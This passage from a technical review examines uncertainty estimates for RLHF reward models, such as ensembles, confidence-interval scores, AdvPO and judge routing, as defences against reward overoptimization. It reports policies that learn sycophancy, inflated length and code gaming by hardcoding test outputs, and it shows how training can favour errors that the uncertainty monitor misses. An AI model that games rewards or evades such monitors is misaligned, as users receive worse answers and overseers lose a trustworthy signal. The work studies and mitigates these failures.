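If several annotators have judged the same pairs, developers can detect this problem by looking for pairs where the two answers have nearly identical embeddings but the annotators agree on which is better. The reward model predicts an almost even split for such a pair. If 19 of 20 annotators choose the same answer, the embeddings probably don't capture the difference they noticed.

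It is hard to know how often embeddings merge good and bad responses. Fein and colleagues found that removing a single direction did little to reduce sycophancy or sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. This suggests that the embedding mixes these features with others, but it doesn't prove that good and bad responses have nearly the same embedding. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding that responses exploiting sycophancy and responses exploiting length occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's representation. This overlap is less harmful than one between good and bad responses, because a correction to the head could still lower the reward for both kinds of exploit.

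### Features that every ensemble member rewarded

The main evidence that uncertainty estimates miss shared errors comes from ensembles built by Eisenstein and colleagues. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. This let them compare ensembles of five models with different pretraining to ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning.

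Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, one of TL;DR summaries and the other of helpful replies in a dialogue. The third rewarded news summaries for being consistent with the article.

On ordinary held-out data, the 25 models in each group were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 TL;DR summaries, it gave its choices an average reward of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Measured against the differently pretrained models, the selecting model overrated its choices by 0.53. Comparing it with models that shared its pretraining showed less than half of this (0.25). Across the two preference tasks and all three model sizes, the share shown by this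 comparison ranged from 27 to 59 per cent.

The rest depends on the pretrained network, which the confidence-interval score treats as fixed. These figures don't include errors common to all T5 models.

Averaging the rewards of an ensemble did help. In the best-of-64 test with the largest models, a larger T5 evaluator rated the chosen summary above one from the starting policy 85.3 per cent of the time for single reward models, 87.3 per cent for ensembles with shared pretraining, and 90.0 per cent for ensembles with different pretraining. But when Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning, several faults appeared even with the more diverse ensembles:

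- In the dialogue task, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8 per cent in the preference data to roughly 50 per cent.
- TL;DR summaries became twice as long, and the longest stretch of text they had in common with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that gives no figures can't get one wrong, but it also tells the reader less.

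Policies trained against individual members changed in much the same way, although only three of the five reached the 50 per cent level for lists. This is indirect evidence that the members agreed, because it comes from the policies' responses and not from the spread of rewards on them. Agreement would also explain why subtracting the members' standard deviation from their average reward usually worked no better than using the average alone. If disagreement had flagged the remaining errors, penalizing it should have helped more.

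Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but understate it far from the training data. A policy can move to a region where every ensemble member extrapolates in the same wrong direction. This explanation fits the summaries, because preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than rejected ones and the policy greatly exaggerated that difference. It explains the lists less well, because about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists.

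Some of the increase in lists may also have been a real improvement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares four reward models with human judgments and finds that they come closest to people's preferences on structured answers, with an average discrepancy of about 15 per cent. The discrepancies are large for jargon and vague statements.

### What disagreement can measure

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why averaging can help while disagreement misses the errors that remain. Suppose each of $J$ judges makes an error $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all of them and the $u_j$ are independent with equal variance. For the average error $\bar e$ and the expected disagreement $D$,

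$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb E[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The common error doesn't appear in the second formula. If five judges have a common error variance of 1 and an individual error variance of 0.1, their average has an error variance of 1.02 and their disagreement is 0.08. If they have no common error and an individual error variance of 2, their disagreement is twenty times as large, at 1.6, but their average has an error variance of only 0.4.

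No statistic computed from the judges' scores alone can recover an error that all the judges share. If we add any quantity to a response's true quality and subtract it from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. The confidence-interval score can't recover the shared error either, because it depends only on embeddings. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as new human ratings or answers that a program can check.

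In one of the audits by Afrin and Shihab, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.56 between their errors. This correlation may be overstated, because the audit measured errors against another learned judge, and Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. The choice of reference matters a lot, since two possible reference judges had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and $-0.21$ on open-ended prompts.

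### How weakly disagreement tracked individual errors

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already compared ensemble disagreement with the error on individual comparisons. They trained an "oracle" reward model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries, then used its predicted probabilities to sample labels for a smaller training set. They fine-tuned ensembles of small language models on that set. Because the oracle defined the true probabilities, they could measure the error of each prediction.

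Gleave and Irving found a rank correlation between disagreement and error of 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42. They calculated that disagreement explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in error. Using disagreement to choose 4,096 pairs for annotators to compare also worked no better than choosing them at random. They suspected that members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model were too similar, and later experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues support this explanation.

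The labels contained no systematic bias relative to the oracle, so these conditions should have favoured an uncertainty estimate. But here too, chance limits how well any score can correlate with individual errors. If the errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations mostly within a factor of 1.5 of a typical value, even a perfect uncertainty score would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.4. The summaries came from an existing data set, and uncertainty might vary more in summaries from a policy trained to exploit the reward model. Gleave and Irving also caution that they studied only summarization. Their result is a good reason not to rely on disagreement to flag errors in single responses, but it doesn't show that disagreement fails during overoptimization.

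### Whether a measure of distance does better

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that future work examine methods that explicitly represent how far responses have shifted from the preference data. The confidence-interval score does this to some extent. If a policy starts ending its answers with a string of symbols that no training response contained, every ensemble member may happen to reward the symbols, but the score built from $H$ would still rise. With $\lambda=1$ and $b=1$, it would rise by 1 for each unit along this untested direction.

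The score would barely flag the lists. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their dialogue reward models on about 22,000 comparisons. If 8 per cent of responses were lists, independently within each pair, about 3,200 pairs compared a list with ordinary prose. If list format has its own direction in the embedding, and turning an answer into a list moves it one unit in that direction, the change gives a score of only $1/\sqrt{3{,}200}\approx0.018$. Individual lists are not unusual, so the score stays low even though the proportion of lists is new.

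A simple count would reveal that change, since a rise from 8 to 50 per cent in a sample of 500 responses is about 35 standard errors. But the count shows only that the policy has changed, so someone still has to judge whether the lists are better.

Extreme versions of a familiar feature are a harder case. In the example of 10,000 pairs that differ by 100 words, the first 100 extra words might improve an answer by 1 while further words add nothing. A linear head that credits every 100 words with 1 would then overrate an answer with 1,000 extra words by 9. That answer's score is 0.10, a tenth of the score for one unit of movement in an untested direction. The score grows with distance, but along a well-covered direction it grows too slowly to reflect the chance that the reward stops being linear. A Gaussian process with a distance-based kernel would handle this case better, though it would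 miss the lists for the same reason.

### Good responses that raise an alarm

The opposite error can occur when a good response is unusual. Suppose a parent asks how much medicine to give a child, and the policy has learned to ask for the child's weight first. If the preference data contain no clarifying questions, this response can get a high uncertainty score even though it is better than a guess. If its reward is accurate, the high score is a false alarm. If its reward is too low, the score correctly indicates an error, but a monitor looking for overrated responses has still flagged the wrong one.

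False alarms could become more common as the policy improves. Preference data often contain responses from earlier, weaker models, so an answer may look unfamiliar because it is better than any of them. A threshold based on the starting policy's responses would then produce more false alarms later in training.

Both kinds of error can occur in the same batch. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses are novel, and 50 of these are overrated. Of the other 800, 100 are overrated because of a familiar bias. If an alarm flags exactly the novel responses, 25 per cent of the flagged responses are overrated, and a third of all overrated responses are flagged.

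False alarms are easier to correct than misses. Developers can send flagged responses to annotators, whose comparisons will show whether the reward is right and add data where there was none. Finding misses requires rating a random sample of highly rewarded responses that the score did not flag. These ratings should come from people or methods unlikely to share the original annotators' bias, because ratings with the same bias would agree with the wrong reward.

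### How much overoptimization comes from drift

A score that detects only novelty would still be useful if most overoptimization came from responses drifting away from the training data. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to this drift. But a gold model's labels are correct by definition, so such experiments can't measure how much overoptimization comes from biased labels. The deliberate mislabelling by Zhang and colleagues can't measure this either, because the errors were random rather than biased towards any feature of the responses.

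Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured known faults directly in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, so their evidence is more relevant. They trained policies with ordinary PPO, with a KL penalty, and with the average reward of an ensemble. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Code gaming means passing visible tests with tricks such as hardcoding the expected outputs.

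| Fault | Starting policy | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Reward ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 219 |
| Code gaming rate | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 40.6% |

The ensemble removed 53 per cent of the increase in sycophancy, 61 per cent of the increase in length and 31 per cent of the increase in code gaming. Results for two other base models were within four percentage points. The KL penalty, which limits drift directly, removed 41, 40 and 25 per cent of these increases, respectively.

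These percentages are a rough guide to what an uncertainty score would catch. Averaging a few models leaves some of their individual errors in place, and a stronger KL penalty would have removed more of every fault. Beigi and colleagues say that disagreement between reward models can't effectively detect such faults, because the models share the biases of their training data. They infer this from how the trained policies behaved, which is weaker evidence than measuring disagreement on the faulty responses. Still, a large part of each fault remained despite both defences, so it is unsafe to assume that drift accounts for nearly all overoptimization.

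Developers can estimate what share of their own reward model's error the alarm misses. At a late checkpoint, they can collect independent human ratings for a random sample of responses, measure the average gap between the learned reward and those ratings, and calculate how much of it comes from responses below the alarm threshold. Suppose the average gap is 2.0 overall and 1.5 among the 40 per cent of responses below the threshold. Those responses contribute 0.6 (40 per cent of 1.5) to the overall average, so the alarm misses 30 per cent of the total gap. Penalizing the uncertainty score during training could raise this share, because errors with low scores would then be the easiest to exploit.

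Developers can run a first test on existing benchmarks, which takes less compute because it needs no policy training. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses three benchmarks that target reward-model biases: RM-Bench-Hard, JudgeBiasBench and Arena-StyleConflict. Arena-StyleConflict contains real human votes on pairs where people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted response. Developers can compute the score under $H$ for the difference between the two responses in each pair, then check whether it is higher for pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. If the biases come from well-covered directions, the score should identify the wrongly ranked pairs no better than chance, even if it works well on unfamiliar text.

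## Acting on the score during training

If the confidence-interval score flags errors in the learned reward, a policy trained to avoid high scores should give better responses than one trained on the proxy reward alone. People can compare the two policies' responses directly, so this test doesn't need a gold model. But an improvement is only indirect evidence, because penalizing high scores also keeps the policy near the preference data, which might help even if the score doesn't identify which rewards are wrong. A lack of improvement is also ambiguous, because the penalty may have been too weak or too strong.

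### Subtracting the score from each reward

The simplest intervention replaces each response's reward by

$$\hat r(x,y)-\gamma\,u(x,y),$$

where $u$ is the uncertainty estimate and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\gamma=1$, a response with a reward of 3 and a score of 2 counts as 1, and loses to a response with a reward of 2 and a score of 0.1. Earlier work on ensembles used the members' average reward for $\hat r$ and their variance for $u$. Zhang and colleagues also tried this with the confidence-interval score.

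With that score and $\gamma=1$, the penalized reward is the lowest reward that any head in the confidence region gives to the response. The head that gives the lowest reward can differ between responses, although the reward model scores them all with a single head, which has a single error.

### AdvPO and the worst head for a whole batch

AdvPO, short for adversarial policy optimization, uses one worst head for all the responses. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the reference responses. The policy then solves

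$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_M\le b}\;\phi^\top g-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

To find the minimum, write $\phi=\hat\phi+v$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $v^\top g$ is at least $-\|v\|_M\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$, and $\|v\|_M$ is at most $b$. The vector $v=-b\,M^{-1}g/\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$ attains this limit, so

$$\min_{\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_M\le b}\phi^\top g=\hat\phi^\top g-b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}.$$

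The penalty is $b$ times the length of $g$, measured in the norm of $M^{-1}$. Training therefore needs no search for the worst head. For each batch, the code computes $g$ and gives every response its reward under the worst head,

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-b\,\frac{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}},$$

and PPO uses these rewards as usual. Holding the worst head fixed during a gradient step is correct, because the derivative of the penalty with respect to $g$ is the same vector, $b\,M^{-1}g/\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$.

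Suppose a batch has two responses whose embeddings differ from the reference by $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, with $M$ the identity matrix and $b=1$. Each response has a score of 1, so the average per-response penalty is 1. But the two differences average to $g=(0,0)$, so AdvPO's penalty is 0. Any head in the region that overrates one response underrates the other by the same amount, so the average reward is unchanged. By the triangle inequality, AdvPO's penalty is never larger than the average per-response penalty. Zhang and colleagues expect the milder penalty to give better policies.

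If both responses move to $(1,0)$ instead, both penalties equal 1. The best argument for AdvPO is that a policy that exploits an error in the head usually moves many responses in the same direction, which lengthens $g$, while ordinary variation between responses mostly cancels out.

AdvPO can also raise the reward of an uncertain response. Suppose three responses differ from the reference by $(2,0)$ and a fourth by $(-2,0)$, so the average difference is $g=(1,0)$. The worst head lowers the first three rewards by 2 each and raises the fourth by 2, although all four responses have the same uncertainty score. Raising the fourth reward makes sense only if the developer cares about the average reward.

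The cancellation also requires all the errors to come from one linear head. Suppose the first coordinate measures length, and the true reward falls by 1 for each unit of departure from the reference length in either direction. The proxy adds 0.5 for each extra unit. The longer response then has a proxy reward of 0.5 and the shorter one $-0.5$, while both have a true reward of $-1$. The proxy overestimates their true rewards by 1.5 and 0.5, an average of 1, but the batch penalty is still 0. The milder batch penalty therefore does not discourage a problem that the per-response penalty would have discouraged.

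Even when the errors cancel, they may affect different users. One user might get the longer response and another the shorter one, and an accurate average reward does little to help the user whose response was overrated.

### Win rates and their sampling error

Zhang and colleagues trained policies on real human preferences and compared their responses on 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order. If its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people judged the pair and the majority decided.

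The paper gives no intervals, but we can calculate them. If a policy wins a share $w$ of $n$ prompts and loses a share $l$, the standard error of $w-l$ is $\sqrt{(w+l-(w-l)^2)/n}$. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Comparison | Data set | Win | Loss | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response penalty against PPO | HH | 33.5% | 27% | 6.5 (−4.2 to 17.2) |
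| | TL;DR | 50% | 30% | 20 (2.9 to 37.1) |
| AdvPO against PPO | HH | 31% | 20% | 11 (1.2 to 20.8) |
| | TL;DR | 75% | 18% | 57 (41.8 to 72.2) |
| AdvPO against per-response penalty | HH | 36% | 24.5% | 11.5 (0.8 to 22.2) |
| | TL;DR | 67% | 30% | 37 (19.1 to 54.9) |
| AdvPO against PPO with references | HH | 35.5% | 25% | 10.5 (−0.2 to 21.2) |
| | TL;DR | 55% | 39% | 16 (−2.7 to 34.7) |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without references | HH | 36.5% | 30.5% | 6 (−5.3 to 17.3) |
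| | TL;DR | 74% | 17% | 57 (42.0 to 72.0) |

The per-response penalty has a clear advantage over PPO only on TL;DR. AdvPO beats PPO on both data sets, but when PPO also uses reference responses, the intervals for AdvPO's advantage include zero on both. The intervals account only for variation in the choice of prompts, so training with a different random seed could shift the results further.

Much of AdvPO's large gain on TL;DR may therefore come from the reference responses. AdvPO beats its own version without references by 57 points, the same as its margin over PPO. Win rates needn't be transitive, but the simplest reading is that AdvPO without references is about as good as PPO on this data set. This result also casts doubt on the claim that a milder penalty works better. The per-response penalty uses no references either, yet AdvPO beats it by only 37 points. The paper doesn't directly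 compare AdvPO without references to the per-response penalty, which would settle the question.

In PPO, subtracting the reference response's reward only shifts all rewards for a prompt by the same amount, which leaves the best policy the same but may make training less noisy. In AdvPO, leaving out the reference responses turns $g$ into the plain average embedding. If all embeddings share a large common component, the worst head then mostly changes the weight on that component, which hardly distinguishes one response from another.

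A comparison with ensembles looks more favourable to the score. On TL;DR, a per-response penalty based on the confidence-interval score beat the same kind of penalty based on an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models by 64 per cent to 26. On HH the result was 39.5 per cent to 31, and the interval for the difference includes zero. But the policy penalised with the score trained on the reward from a 7-billion-parameter model, while the ensemble policy trained on the average reward from its three smaller models. This difference in reward may have contributed as much to the better result as the uncertainty estimate did.

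Two control runs would make this kind of evidence much stronger. One would raise PPO's KL coefficient from 0.05 until its policy stays as close to the starting model as AdvPO's does. The other would keep AdvPO's penalty but replace $M$ with a multiple of the identity, so that it penalizes distance equally in every direction. If the confidence-interval score still did better, we could attribute the advantage to its information about which directions the preference data covered.

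### Stopping when uncertainty keeps rising

Researchers can also use the score to decide when to stop training, without changing the reward. To choose AdvPO's final checkpoint, Zhang and colleagues looked for a high reward on validation prompts without a continuous increase in uncertainty. For PPO, they chose the checkpoint with the highest validation reward.

The difference in how checkpoints are selected is another possible reason for AdvPO's lead. PPO's rule tends to select checkpoints where overoptimization has inflated the validation reward. Applying the uncertainty rule to the saved PPO checkpoints would require no further training and would show how much of the improvement comes from the stopping rule alone.

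To automate the rule, we have to define a continuous increase. A natural choice is to stop after three increases in a row. Zhang and colleagues checked their policies every 100 steps, which gives 15 checks in a run of 1,500 steps. If the average score fluctuated at random around a constant level, about 36 per cent of such runs would contain three increases in a row. The rule should therefore also require a minimum total increase. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each check uses 500 fresh responses, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.013, so 0.04 would be a reasonable minimum.

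If the starting policy's responses are the reference, the average score has to rise as soon as the policy learns anything, so a rule that stops training after any sustained increase would stop it almost immediately. We can instead use earlier runs with known true rewards to set a ceiling on the score, and return to the last checkpoint below it.

### Choosing among finished responses

Best-of-$n$ sampling allows a quicker test of pessimism, because it changes only which response we select. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to reproduce an internal layer of the reward model on typical responses from the policy. The network should predict this layer badly on unusual text, so the paper uses its squared error as both the uncertainty estimate and the penalty. This error measures how unfamiliar a response is and, unlike the confidence-interval score, does not reflect how well human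 comparisons determine the reward.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the OASST reward model, and trained the small network only on answers to school maths problems from GSM8K. The other two benchmarks, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, contain harder problems, and BIG-Bench Hard also includes non-mathematical tasks. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answer, first with the best number of candidates and then with 512.

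| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevents most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response gives better answers, so the penalty's success on those benchmarks doesn't show that it identifies errors in the reward. Typical answers may be correct more often, or may more often follow the required format. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 candidates was a long, wrong answer that lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place.

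Some results suggest that the penalty depends on the reward model's features. When the small network learned to reproduce a randomly initialized network, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates was at most 74.9 per cent at any penalty strength, compared with 81.0 per cent when it learned to reproduce the reward model's features. Accuracy also varied with the weight on the penalty, from 72.5 per cent at 0.2 to 80.2 per cent at 0.6.

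A more accurate predictor did not give a better penalty. Larger networks halved the prediction error but lowered accuracy with 512 candidates from around 82 per cent to between 78 and 80 per cent. The paper attributes this drop to the larger networks also learning to predict unusual responses well, which makes them less useful for detecting novelty.

Developers can run the same experiment with the confidence-interval score by choosing the candidate with the highest $\hat r-b\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$, where $z$ is the candidate's embedding minus a reference embedding for the same prompt. This may not work, even though prediction error did. Liu and colleagues selected answers by the lower end of a confidence interval, which hardly reduced overoptimization.

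### Dividing the reward by its uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value of an action by a term that grows with uncertainty:

$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of five value estimates, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement between them, and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement between three simulated annotators. With the paper's settings, $\lambda=2$ and $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, an action worth 10 with both disagreements equal to 1 counts as 3.3. (UARM's reweighting of advantages also shrinks uncertain rewards by a factor.)

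Singha tested the method in grid worlds and on simulated walking robots, not on language models. In the grid worlds, an agent can collect a misleading reward of 4 at trap squares or a reward of 10 at the goal. On the largest grid, the method reduced trap visits in the last 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274 (93.6 per cent). But the agent's average reward was only 1.23, while walking straight to the goal would earn about 8.2 (10 minus 0.1 for each of 18 steps). The agent apparently avoided the traps without reliably reaching the goal.

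The paper assumes that the expected error is bounded by an increasing function of the two disagreements. This assumption means that small disagreements guarantee a small error, so it excludes biases that annotators or models share. The simulation also builds in part of the connection between disagreement and error, because one annotator's noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 on trap squares and 0.2 elsewhere. An ablation on the smallest grid provides better evidence. The agent hit the trap 16.2 times with ordinary Q-learning, 4 times when only the disagreement between value estimates discounted the reward, and about zero times when both disagreements did.

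One of the paper's headline results conflicts with its own data. The paper reports that observed and true return differ by 3.2 with discounting and by 77.6 without, but the returns in the same table are 9.1 and $-4.0$, which differ by 13.1.

Division is also a poor fit for rewards learned from comparisons, because these have no meaningful zero. Suppose response A has a reward of 2 and no uncertainty, while B has a reward of 3 that the method divides by 2. A scores higher, 2 to 1.5. Subtracting 5 from both original rewards changes none of the predicted preferences, but A now scores $-3$ and B scores $-2/2=-1$, so B ranks first. When rewards are negative, division makes more uncertain responses look better. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty instead of dividing avoids this problem.

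### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A high uncertainty score can also trigger a check that uses more compute, instead of a penalty. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sends uncertain pairs of responses to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. This can correct an overestimate without discouraging good responses just because they are unusual.

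Their reward model reads both responses together and predicts the difference in reward, so there is no arbitrary offset for each prompt. It passes its last-layer embedding through fixed random cosine functions to get a feature vector $f$, which lets a linear head approximate a Gaussian process. The uncertainty is $\sqrt{1+\lambda f^\top\Sigma f}$, where $\Sigma$ is the inverse of a regularized sum of $ff^\top$ over the training pairs, weighted as in the Hessian. It is therefore a nonlinear analogue of the confidence-interval score built from $H$. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the judge's verdict replaces the predicted difference.

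Xu and colleagues trained the model, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 6,766 human comparisons. They then compared using uncertainty to choose which pairs to send to the judge with choosing the same number at random.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent | Accuracy, most uncertain | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
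| | all | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | all | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 44 per cent of pairs to the judge achieved 69 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 45 per cent for random pairs. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but the advantage remained after accounting for time. On RewardBench, routing by uncertainty reached 90.6 per cent accuracy in 540 seconds, compared with 89.1 per cent in 541 seconds for random routing.

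This is good evidence that the uncertainty estimate finds cases where a stronger judge helps. It doesn't show how well the estimate distinguishes good from bad predictions within a topic. DeepSeek-R1's biggest advantages on RM-Bench were in maths and code, so part of the gain may come from sending pairs on those topics to the judge. A rule that sends only maths and code pairs would be a useful baseline.

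On RM-Bench's hard subset, which tests resistance to misleading style, the reward model's accuracy was 44.9 per cent, below chance. Routing the 44 per cent of all pairs with the highest uncertainty to the judge raised it to 65.3 per cent, compared with 78.9 for the judge alone. On the easy subset, the same routing reached 93.6 per cent, compared with the judge's 94.0. Many of the remaining errors were therefore cases where style misled the reward model but its uncertainty was low, as we would expect for a familiar bias.

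Xu and colleagues also trained policies with the router, on about 20,000 prompts with four responses each. A response's advantage is its average reward difference from the other three, so the judge's verdicts can be used directly in the calculation. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, the win rate was 28.1 per cent without the judge and 29.8 per cent when the router sent it 18.3 per cent of pairs. Sending the judge 17.5 per cent of pairs at random gave 28.5 per cent. The paper reports no error bars, but with 500 questions, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, which is larger than any of these differences. The router clearly improves accuracy on fixed pairs, but its benefit for trained policies is uncertain.

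### Testing the score again after using it

Training with a penalty selects responses that combine a high proxy reward with a low score. These include good responses, but also responses whose errors the score can't detect. Suppose the policy can choose between three kinds of response, with a penalty equal to the score:

| Response | Proxy reward | True reward | Score | Proxy minus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
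| Accurate | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Overrated and unfamiliar | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Overrated through a familiar bias | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

With the penalty, the policy learns to exploit the familiar bias instead of giving unfamiliar responses. The score falls from 2.0 to 0.1, so someone watching it would think the penalty had solved the problem, but the reward gap falls only from 2.0 to 1.5 and the true reward doesn't change.

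A low or stable uncertainty score is therefore weak evidence of accurate rewards when training penalises uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues found that uncertainty stayed stable under AdvPO but rose sharply under PPO. This alone shows only that AdvPO optimised what it was designed to optimise. The gold reward, which stayed high under AdvPO in the same synthetic experiment, is better evidence.

To test whether the score still detects errors after a policy is trained with a penalty on it, we need new responses from that policy, with independent estimates of their true reward. Tests on an ordinary PPO policy can't establish this. If the score's correlation with the gap between learned and true reward is weaker on the new responses, that doesn't prove the policy has learned to evade the score, because the penalty also narrows the range of scores. For example, if the correlation was 0.40 and the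 penalty cuts the standard deviation of the scores to a quarter of its original value, the correlation falls to about 0.11 even if the underlying relationship hasn't changed.

It is more informative to compare responses with similar proxy rewards and scores from the two policies. If the penalized policy's responses have larger gaps, training has favoured errors that the score misses. With 500 responses from each policy and a standard deviation of 1 in the gap, the difference between the average gaps has a standard error of 0.06, so a moderate shift would be detectable.

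With AdvPO, we should also record the per-response scores, since they can rise while the batch penalty stays small.

The other interventions also put selection pressure on the score. Choosing among 15 checkpoints and four values of $b$ picks one policy out of 60, which is mild pressure compared with optimising against the score at every step. Best-of-$n$ selection with a penalty favours responses whose uncertainty is underestimated, just as ordinary best-of-$n$ favours responses whose reward is overestimated, and the effect grows with $n$. A router leaves reward errors uncorrected when the score is below its threshold, so the policy can still learn to exploit them. With all of these interventions, developers should keep some human ratings of low-score responses out of training and checkpoint selection.
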